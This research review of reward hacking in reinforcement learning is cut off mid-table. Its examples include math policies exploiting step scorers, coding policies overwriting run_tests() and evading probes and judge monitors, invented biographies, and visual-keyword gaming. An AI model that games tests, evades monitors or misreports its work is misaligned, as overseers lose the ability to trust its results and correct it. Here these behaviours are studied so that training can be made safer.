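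In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They again used the lowest step score as the reward, and trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the AIME 2024 exam. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy's entire response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

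An earlier direct attack on the same scorer had not revealed the problem. Tiwari and colleagues used the scorer's gradients to search for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise its scores for faulty solutions. On new problems, these sequences barely changed the scores or lowered them. The same attack on a smaller scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924.

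The Skywork scorer failed in training too, but differently. Its reward was the score of the last step, which climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rewording, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because accuracy had barely moved. AIME problems are also very hard for a model this small, so it had few chances to earn reward with correct solutions.

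Policies can also exploit scorers that read the whole response before giving a verdict, although such scorers should not mistake an empty reply for the start of a solution. Rahman and colleagues used language models that write a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution, and rewarded the policy with the final verdict. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems dropped to near zero. The policy would attempt the problem, then append an unrelated one that it could already solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward.

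Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a simple format rule, which required exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Under that rule, a policy trained with a scorer that output explanations with its verdicts averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the known answers. The rule is also an added check, applied before the scorer, and in this case it turned a reward that had failed completely into a useful one.

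Tan and colleagues gave their scorer even more information. The scorer, a judge model (GPT-OSS-20B), read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response, and rated the reasoning as a whole at 0, 0.5 or 1. Tan and colleagues call it a process reward model, though it doesn't score reasoning steps separately. When its ratings were the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose for the first 300 training steps, reaching 44.0%. Then responses became much longer, because the judge gave higher ratings to wordy answers, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose towards 1.0.

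The collapsed policy used almost the same trick as Rahman and colleagues' policy. Tan and colleagues sampled three responses to a hard number theory problem. All three started sensibly, then drifted into the same exercise about perpendicular vectors and boxed its answer, 2. The judge rewarded such responses even when the prompt included a reference solution.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Agrawal that used a process reward model as the reward for whole solutions. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, and training collapsed for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, dropped from 71.11% to 31.16%.

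### When step scores join the answer check

Cheng and colleagues also ran PURE with an answer check on about 800 of its 8,000 training problems, leaving step scores as the only reward on the rest. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, just as it had without the answer check. By step 80 the policy's average score on the five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, training was stable and the policy averaged 53.3%, five points above the policy trained on the answer check alone.

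Most of those five points come from AMC23, a small benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with the step scores and 60.0% without them. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. But two other policies also improved, from 43.8% to 47.6% and from 40.6% to 43.3%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding a check, because the combined reward differed from the control in two ways. It added step scores, and it included the answer check on only a tenth of the 8,000 problems, while the control runs had it on all of them. Either change could have contributed to the collapse with the sum. The comparison between the sum and the minimum is more reliable, since those two runs had the same scorer and the same mix of problems.

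Even the minimum failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while training Qwen2.5-7B. For the first 360 steps, some wrong responses were long and repetitive, but this did no harm. At step 361 the answer check began to accept long, repetitive responses as well. The policy learned to repeat itself within five updates, and by step 365 both the reward and accuracy had fallen sharply. Neither check could detect the problem, because the answer check assessed only the result and the step scorer's training data contained no such repetition.

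Cheng and colleagues then added another check, which measured repeated text and gave zero to repetitive responses that the answer check had accepted. It didn't help much, because the policy switched to repeating the same content in near-synonyms, which the measure missed. It's hard to say how much the step scores contributed to the collapse, since the answer check also accepted the harmful responses. But the run shows that including a trustworthy answer check in the reward doesn't guarantee stable training.

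Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reused PURE's code and settings with a new step scorer. They trained the scorer on PRM800K's human labels, used the minimum step score, and kept the answer check on 10% of problems. Each of the three policies they tried learned to exploit this combination in at least one run, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so too quickly for them to evaluate it. No run with the answer check alone was interrupted this way. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was therefore enough to protect PURE's scorer but not this one, even though both were trained on the same labels.

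Stopping early could still improve results. At the last checkpoint before the exploit took over, the smallest policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 46.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on the answer check alone. But a developer would need an oracle to know when to stop.

Gadetsky and colleagues also built a scorer without human labels. They had a language model consider several solutions together, took the probability it assigned to "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and trained the scorer to favour the error positions that these probabilities made most plausible. When they combined this scorer with the answer check, both policies specialised in mathematics completed training with no sign of cheating, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B again found an exploit. The scorer trained on labels and the one trained without them had been about equally good at choosing the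 best of eight finished solutions, with 60.0% and 60.1% of their choices correct. As with the fallback judges, performance on ordinary solutions didn't predict which scorer would better resist exploitation in training.

Rahman and colleagues' weighted average allows a closer comparison, though their baseline reward used the scorer's own verdict rather than a known answer. They trained one policy on the verdict alone and another on a reward in which the share of correct steps counted for 40%, with the format rule in both. Adding the step score produced the least accurate policy of the four methods they compared. That policy had learned to break its work into tiny steps. A problem about number bases that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, some of which only restated the notation.

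Those extra steps are correct, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't have prevented the exploit. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, the step component is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Adding 20 trivial steps raises it to 0.4 × 28/30, or 0.37, without improving the solution. Another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, pushed the policy towards single-step solutions.

### Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is right

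Multiplying the step score by the answer score avoids these incentives for wrong answers, because a wrong answer earns nothing however good its steps look. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the collapse but added almost no accuracy. The policy scored 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the answer check alone, and both scored 80.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

Tan and colleagues got better results from the same judge by changing the order of the calculation. Their method, PAPO, computes one advantage from the answer check over the whole group and another from the judge's ratings over the right answers only, then adds the two. Suppose four of eight responses are right, and the judge rates three of those 1 and the fourth, which is careless, 0.5. Multiplying the answer score by the judge's rating gives the careful responses an advantage of +1.21, the careless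 one +0.13 and the wrong ones −0.94. PAPO gives them +1.58, −0.73 and −1, which more than doubles the gap between careful and careless work. PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, averaged over three runs.

When every answer in a group is right, the product equals the judge's rating, so the two methods give identical advantages. Tan and colleagues attribute the product's weak result partly to these groups, but the difference between the methods must come from groups that mix right and wrong answers.

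They also tested whether the judge's ratings mattered by replacing them with random numbers or with the length of the response. These runs are the cleanest test of adding a bad score, because the answer check stayed in place on every problem. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Added to the answer check | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0% | 43.0% |
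| Judge's rating, right answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score with three levels, right answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all responses | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Rewarding length in every response destroyed the policy, even though the reward always included a reliable answer check. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the answer check contributes nothing, and length alone decides which response training reinforces. Restricting the length score to right answers kept the final loss to 2.5 points. The restriction limited the damage but didn't make the score useful, and the random scores did harm under the same restriction.

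Agrawal tried almost the opposite condition, consulting the process reward model only when every response in the group had failed. According to Gupta and Joshi, this avoided the reward hacking seen when the model was the whole reward. That comparison doesn't show that the arrangement beats an answer check alone. The result is still surprising, because a single accepted trick gets the largest advantage when every response in the group has failed. A likely explanation is that the answer check penalises the same trick on every problem the policy sometimes solves. Similarly, planted wrong answers faded in Li and colleagues' toy experiment when the verifier rejected them elsewhere. If that explanation is right, the protection would weaken on problems the policy almost never solves, such as the AIME problems that Tiwari and colleagues gave to their small model.

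## Code: test suites, cheating detectors and repaired tests

The verifier scores a program by running a set of tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one. Most setups give the policy the main reward only if every test passes, and some add a small reward for code that runs at all.

A response that doesn't solve the problem can still pass in two ways. First, the tests may not cover the case it gets wrong. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Second, the response can alter the tests if the training environment lets the policy's code overwrite the files or functions that score it.

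Adding tests can catch errors that a weak test suite misses, but it doesn't stop a response that replaces the tests, because the response replaces the new ones too. The obvious fix is to lock the test files, but researchers have often left them editable on purpose to study how this kind of cheating starts and how well an added detector can stop it.

### How a few cheating examples spread

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where cheating is easy to do and to measure. The policy must reach a target by arithmetic on a given set of numbers, using each number once. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target to a value it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The oracle is an exact calculation on the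 original numbers.

Eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating in about 60% of its responses. The other six got better at the real task.

Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the same GRPO training, but first trained those six models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In about 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated by rewriting the test when it couldn't find an answer. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

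Following common practice, Khalifa and colleagues had already filtered those solutions to keep only the ones that passed the test. But o4-mini could rewrite that test, so the filter removed honest failures and kept every successful cheat. When they also used the exact calculation to remove the cheats, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated during GRPO and solved about 78% of problems, more than in any other arm.

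The proportion of cheats in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after seeing nearly 200 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. Those datasets also differed in size, but when Khalifa and colleagues held the size at 2,000 and raised the proportion of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20%, all three small models they tested began cheating earlier.

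### A penalty that worked, with an exact detector

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalizing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that cheated most, by subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward of 1 whenever it cheated. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of problems the model really solved kept rising. Telling the model in the prompt not to touch the test also reduced cheating, but with the stricter wording, the share of problems it really solved fell to zero.

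The smallest penalty probably worked because this model could often solve the problem. A cheat still earned 0.75, which is more than the zero for an honest failure but less than the 1 for a correct answer. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four correct answers and four cheats. Without a penalty, all eight score 1 and the group has no effect on training. With a penalty of 0.25, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the cheats get −1. In a group with one cheat and seven failures, the penalty would do nothing because the cheat would still score highest.

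The penalty also reduced a different kind of cheating on HumanEval, a standard benchmark of ordinary programming problems, where some trained models copied expected outputs from the visible tests into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% over the course of training, but was as low as 15% with the penalty.

In the Countdown environment, every cheat involves editing a file in a way the task doesn't allow, so comparing the returned files with the originals is enough to catch it. A detector that checked only the test file would have caught nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheats but none of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's, which all changed the problem file instead.

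### Detectors that make mistakes

Most developers don't have an exact detector. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested imperfect ones on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. A response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles.

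The team ran each arm with ten seeds, and without a detector the policy learned to cheat in all ten runs. In its preliminary runs, with three seeds and half as many training steps, the trained policy cheated on 79% of test problems, up from almost none before training.

One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The team trained it on examples of deception unrelated to these problems. Another was a judge, the large model Qwen3 235B, which rated each response for signs of cheating. A response flagged by either one normally lost 3 points. For comparison, Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the exact labels.

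| Detector | What happened to flagged responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | All ten runs cheated |
| Deception probe | Lost 3 points | Most runs cheated |
| Judge | Lost 3 points | Most runs cheated |
| Exact labels, 10% or 30% flipped at random | Lost 3 points | Cheating no more common than with the probe or judge |
| Exact labels | Removed from the group | Four of ten runs cheated |
| Deception probe | Lost up to 6 points, in proportion to the probe's score | Four of ten runs collapsed into useless answers |
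| Probe trained on this exploit | Lost 3 points | No outbreak in three repeated seeds; cheating also suppressed in seven new ones |

The policy trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at programming than before training. The one trained against the judge improved slightly, but ended up far behind a policy trained without the loophole.

### Why the probe and the judge failed

Wong and colleagues calculated how accurate a detector needs to be. An undetected cheat earns 3.5 points and a detected one earns 0.5, so with a detector that is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 0.8 on average. The policy was solving about 35% of problems honestly when cheating usually began, so an honest attempt was worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or 1.55 points. False alarms reduce that by 0.3 to 1.25, which is still more than a cheat earns.

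The same calculation gives a different answer for the real detectors. On a validation set of coding responses, the probe caught 51% of cheats and flagged 9.6% of honest responses, so the average reward would be 1.97 for a cheat and 1.26 for an honest attempt. The judge caught 67% of cheats and flagged 3.5% of honest responses, so both would average just under 1.5. With the probe, cheating had a higher average reward even before the policy had learned to evade detection. In the training runs, the policy first cheated in ways the probe already missed. Its internal activations shifted later, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text.

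The average reward doesn't fully explain the results. With a simulated detector that is right 70% of the time, a cheat earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, yet that detector did at least as well as the probe and the judge. Its errors were random, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger them. The real detectors got worse as the policy adapted. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it.

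Wong and colleagues also checked those runs with three other judges not used in training, and the judges' accuracy fell by 30–34%. Adding one of them as a second judge would probably have helped less than its accuracy before training suggests.

As with the fallback judges in mathematics, accuracy on a fixed set of responses didn't predict which judge would stay reliable during training. Qwen3 235B and another large model, GLM 5.1, had almost the same validation accuracy, 85.7% and 85.2%, and caught the same share of cheats. Policies trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of test problems, respectively. Asking the judges to reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

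A detector can also become less accurate without any visible cheating. In one run, a probe set to flag responses readily prevented all cheating, but the policy's activations drifted throughout. The probe recognised 89% of cheats collected from other runs before this run, but only 48% afterwards. As Wong and colleagues note, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising flagged reasoning can make cheating harder to see without stopping it.

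The probe trained on this exploit did better. The team built it from the responses of three runs that had learned to cheat, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. Cheating didn't break out, and the activations didn't drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations drifted about as much as they had with the deception probe. This probe also had an easier job, because the policy could solve more of the training problems from the start.

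### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them avoids punishing the policy for false alarms, but four of ten runs still cheated, even with exact labels. The labels counted a response as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Some responses overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, and these earned the same reward as any other correct answer. The policy therefore kept learning to overwrite the tests, and no penalty discouraged it from doing so on problems it couldn't solve.

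In the preliminary runs, discarding flagged responses seemed nearly as good as penalising them when the labels were exact. Cheating reached only 0.9% with discarding and stayed around zero with a penalty. Three seeds and 200 steps weren't enough to reveal the problem. But across all the detectors tested, cheating broke out in four preliminary runs that discarded flagged responses and in only one that penalised them.

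With the deception probe, discarding kept the activations from drifting, presumably because a response that escaped the probe gained nothing over one the probe removed from the group. The policy still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with the judge.

### How strict a detector should be

A stricter detector catches more cheats but also flags more honest work. Wong and colleagues tested the deception probe at three thresholds. The last column shows how the ratio of cheats to honest responses would change if every flagged response were removed.

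| Threshold | Cheats caught | Honest responses flagged | Ratio of cheats to honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% | Falls by 12% |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% | Falls by 46% |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% | Falls by 80% |

The lowest threshold flags two-fifths of honest responses, but it removes a larger share of cheats than of honest work, so the smallest share of the reward goes to cheating. This fits the training results, where small or rare penalties didn't reduce cheating, and cheating became less common as the detector's penalties made up more of the reward.

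Past a certain point, the penalty led training to favour low probe scores over real attempts at the problem. Wong and colleagues tried a graded penalty that took up to 6 points in proportion to the probe's score. An honest but wrong program with a probe score of 0.3 would earn 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 points. A one-line program that makes no attempt at the problem might get a probe score of 0.03 and earn 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 points. If every response in the group fails, training then favours the one-line program. Four of the ten runs with this penalty collapsed this way. In one collapsed run that the team examined, nearly all the responses the probe had flagged were honest.

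None of the detectors could increase the number of coding runs that cheated, because every run without a detector already cheated. The harm is clearer in the team's third environment, where the policy writes short biographies and earns points for detail, correctness and quality. Detail counts double, and without a detector the policy learned to invent facts. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses that a judge flagged, the biographies came out slightly worse on all three measures. Over ten seeds, correctness averaged 0.09 with the judge and 0.11 without it, and quality averaged 0.33 with the judge and 0.39 without it. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the drop in quality is well outside the noise, but the drop in correctness is small.

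The same idea worked with a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems. Correctness rose to 0.32, and the rate of invented biographies fell by 86.2 points. Similar changes also made the detectors work in a medical environment, where the policy earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The original probe had made no difference there, but the improved probe cut this cheating by 22.4 points. The improved probe barely helped with biographies, where it detected only about 30% of the cheats that emerged during training.

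The workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also uses Qwen3-4B with overwritable tests and a medical environment. It reports that the best interventions matched training without the loophole and didn't significantly increase cheating. Wong and colleagues conclude more cautiously that none of their methods fully removed cheating without some loss of performance.

### Cheating returns when honest reward is scarce

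In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) used the same run_tests() loophole to study when cheating takes hold. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with five seeds each, and saw the same three phases in every run. For about the first ten steps, the policy often replaced the tests with real tests, which its own solution then failed. Next, it went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, it returned to replacing the tests, this time with code that printed a message and checked nothing.

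At the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When they couldn't overwrite the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%. The same models trained without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang suspected that cheating came back because the policy got so little reward for solving problems honestly. They first replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems and never went back to cheating, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. Next they capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, lowering the cap in stages from 50 to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

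That second experiment resembles a strict check that rejects correct programs. Suppose a group of 16 contains four correct programs, one response that replaces the tests and eleven failures. The cheating response gets an advantage of +1.48. Now suppose the developer adds stricter tests, and three of the four correct programs fail them for a trivial reason. The cheating response still passes, because it never runs the tests, and its advantage rises to +2.65. If the fourth correct program fails too, the advantage rises to +3.87. Rejecting a correct program also does more harm than Wu and Tang's cap did, because the cap only ignored surplus correct programs, while training makes a rejected program less likely.

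Repaired test suites can easily have this flaw. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. None of these studies trained a policy with a stricter test suite that it could overwrite, so the harm is still a prediction.

Wong and colleagues' results partly support it. When they trained Qwen3-4B on easier problems without a detector, the model cheated in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the cheating.

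But making honest reward more plentiful doesn't always help. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests reduced the advantages of the first cheats, yet cheating became just as widespread in the end. Partial credit may not be enough when the policy can get the full reward by cheating, because a program that passes half the tests still earns less than one that replaces them all.

### A detector that reversed the reward

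Wu and Tang also tried a detector based on internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach, and took the average difference between the model's activations for the two. They then scored each response by how strongly its activations pointed in that direction. If z is the standardised score and α sets the strength of the penalty, the reward r for a response with an above-average score becomes either

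r − αz or r × (1 − ασ(z))

where σ(z) is a number between 0.5 and 1 that grows with z. With α = 2, subtracting the penalty reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 64.8%, and multiplying reduced it to 24.9%. For Llama, the rates fell from 78.9% to 47.8% and 15.1%. Multiplying also left both models better at solving problems than the subtracted penalty did. Wu and Tang report no spread between seeds for these figures.

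An example shows why subtracting and multiplying have different effects. A successful cheat earns 3.5 and an honest failure earns 0.5. If the cheat has z = 1, subtracting lowers its reward to 1.5, which is still more than an unflagged failure earns, while multiplying lowers it to −1.62. The size of α matters for the same reason. With α = 1, multiplying leaves the cheat with 0.94, still more than the failure earns, and Phi-4-mini kept cheating 84.0% of the time.

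This detector's success doesn't contradict the failure of Wong and colleagues' deception probe, since the models, detectors and penalties all differed. Wu and Tang also found that the direction barely changed when they extracted it again from policies trained without a penalty, but this doesn't rule out drift in a policy trained against it for longer.

### Stricter tests where the policy can't overwrite them

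The danger of stricter tests depends on whether the policy can cheat in a way they miss. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared weak and strict tests that the policy couldn't change. The weak tests came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and the strict ones came from MBPP+, which has about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds per arm. The strict tests replaced the weak ones, so the experiment measures the effect of a better check, not exactly that of an additional one.

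The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on other problems, the policy trained on strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang scored both policies with MBPP+ tests, which should if anything have favoured the policy trained on them. In two other model families, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

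The large amount of undeserved reward did little damage because the wrong programs that passed mostly contained ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training. Their share of the reward was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow. In the largest group of these errors, Zhang found 55 different wrong programs and no sign of a common trick. A bug that happens to pass the tests on one problem doesn't help the policy on the next, whereas code that replaces run_tests() works on all of them. The toy experiment by Li and colleagues showed the same difference.

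Zhang could also predict which problems would produce the undeserved reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. The count for each problem correlated strongly with the reward that wrong programs later received on it (rank correlation 0.80). The share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests was 43.8 percentage points higher on problems the audit had marked as leaky than on clean ones. The audit did not show how little harm the leaks would do.

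The strict tests weren't perfect either. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found only 47.57% clearly wrong, so some of the rest may have been acceptable. Rejecting honest work didn't lead the policy to cheat, probably because no available cheat would have passed. The result comes from small models and short training, so it is weak evidence about a larger policy with more time to find reusable weaknesses.

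### When the policy is slow to find the exploit

Models don't always learn to cheat, even in an environment full of exploits. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes a set of about 750 coding problems that it built with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Each problem has a secure verifier and an exploitable one, and the gap between their scores measures cheating. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap grew five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the gap came from honest programs with bugs that the exploitable verifier had missed.

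In Wong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a smaller model from the same family learned to cheat in every run. One likely reason is that their exploit worked on every problem, while a trick that works on one of EleutherAI's problems often fails on the next.

EleutherAI suspects that the model family matters too. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

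## Vision: rewarding mentions of visual evidence

Training for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually checks only the final answer, so the model can earn the reward even if it misreads the image or guesses from the wording of the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted one model's mistakes on visual mathematics problems before and after GRPO training with an answer check. Reasoning mistakes fell substantially, but misreadings of the image hardly changed.

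Yao and colleagues tested one remedy, a reward for mentioning what the image shows, using a keyword matcher to detect the mentions. Reward hacking increased at all four model sizes they tried. The comparison is unusually direct because the reward with the visual check includes everything in the reward without it.

### Three rewards for the same task

Each prompt pairs an image with a request, and the policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to imitate good responses. They then ran GRPO on 649 prompts, using one of three rewards.

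R1 scores only whether the response is a refusal, which it detects from eleven phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky prompt, a refusal earns 3 points and anything else loses 3. On a harmless prompt, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal loses 1.5.

R2 halves a slightly adjusted refusal score, b, and adds credit for matching a reference response:

R2 = 0.5b + 3√c

where c is the share of the reference response's words that also appear in the policy's response. R3 adds a bonus for visual evidence and a penalty for apparent hallucinations:

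R3 = R2 + 0.75√v − 1.6u

A larger model wrote a list of the visible things in each image in advance, with 19 entries on average. Here v is the share of that list that the response mentions, and u is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response. When the policy refuses a risky request, R3 multiplies both new terms by 0.3. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 per word, deduct 0.3 for heavy repetition and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

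The oracle was a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which read the image, the request, its risk label and the reference response. It marked a response as cheating if, for example, the policy refused needlessly, ignored the question or tried to look safe instead of doing the task. The table gives the share of responses marked as cheating on 320 test prompts.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
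| R1: refusal or answer | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2: adds words from a reference response | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3: adds words for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

R3 policies cheated more than R2 policies but less than R1 policies. A developer who compared only R1 and R3 would wrongly conclude that rewarding mentions of visual evidence helped.

### How naming objects earns the bonus

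Suppose an image's list has 19 one-word entries, and a response mentions none of them. Adding the words "man", "table", "window" and "cup", all on the list, earns 0.75 × √(4/19), or 0.34 points. The extra words also lower the hallucination penalty. If 8 of the response's 20 content words were on neither list, the penalty falls from 1.6 × 8/20, or 0.64, to 1.6 × 8/24, or 0.53. After a deduction of 0.04 for length, the response gains 0.41 points, although it answers the question no better.

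The policy can do this without the image by copying nouns from the request or using words such as "man" and "table" that fit many photographs. The matcher also doesn't check what the response says about each object, so a response that puts the cup in the wrong place gets the same credit. Because of the square root, the first object earns 0.17 points and the second only 0.07 more, so the policy can get much of the bonus with a few guesses.

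When all the responses in a group answer the question about equally well, these points can decide which one GRPO reinforces. The trick also works on many prompts, as did the shared wrong answer that spread in Li and colleagues' toy experiment.

Yao and colleagues attribute the rise in cheating to this loophole, but they don't report how many responses used it. The hallucination penalty may have contributed too. It penalises true details that are on neither list, which could push the policy towards vague answers. R3 introduced the bonus and the penalty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

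### Why keywords helped in R2 and hurt in R3

R2's keyword matching is also crude. It counts words such as "the", and a response that contains a quarter of the reference response's words earns half of the available points. R2 still helped, largely because of what R1 lacked.

Under R1, all answers to a harmless request get the same 1.5 points, regardless of quality. If all eight responses in a group are answers, their rewards differ mainly in the length penalty, so training favours the shortest. Yao and colleagues instead attribute the policy's excessive refusals to R1's higher stakes on risky prompts, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which largely cancels differences in stakes between prompts. Under R2, raising coverage from 25% to 50% adds 0.62 points, enough to offset the penalty for 62 extra words. A stock refusal or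 a vague sentence shares few words with a helpful answer, so rewarding word overlap usually favours responses that address the request.

The list covers what is visible in the image, whether or not it is relevant to the answer. A good response about a warning label might mention two of 19 entries, and a bad one might mention ten. R2 already rewarded relevant content, so the new bonus had less to correct and gave the policy another way to raise its score.

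The drop from R1 to R2 may not come entirely from keywords, because R2 also changed the refusal scores. R3 kept R2's formula, so the comparison between R2 and R3 is cleaner, though smaller.

### How strong the evidence for an increase is

Yao and colleagues report neither repeated seeds nor confidence intervals. The increases from R2 to R3 are 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about 7 to 11 of the 320 responses. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points before counting variation between training runs, so the increase at any one model size is not convincing on its own.

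However, all four comparisons show an increase, and chance alone would make all four point the same way only one time in eight. The gap was also larger for the 2B model when the researchers added borderline requests to the training and test prompts. It cheated on 36.7% of 512 test prompts with R3 and 30.6% with R2. Together, these results make an increase likely but leave its size uncertain. By comparison, R2 reduced the 2B model's cheating by 17.1 points from R1, which is hard to attribute to chance.

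All of these runs used GRPO and one family of models, and the oracle belongs to that family too. The visual bonus might do more or less damage under another algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and at most 1 for anything else. GRPO policies exploited this reward on 48–53% of prompts, depending on model size, while policies trained with RLOO, another group-based algorithm, exploited it on 67–68%. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

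### The newly rewarded failure rate

Yao and colleagues use the term "newly rewarded failure rate" for the share of cheats among prompts where training raised the reward. The rate can differ between training runs whose reward curves look the same.

Two hypothetical training runs have the same rise in average reward, and each is tested on 100 prompts. In both, the trained policy gets a higher reward than before on 60 prompts and cheats on 30 of the 100.

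| Prompts | Number | Cheats in run A | Cheats in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
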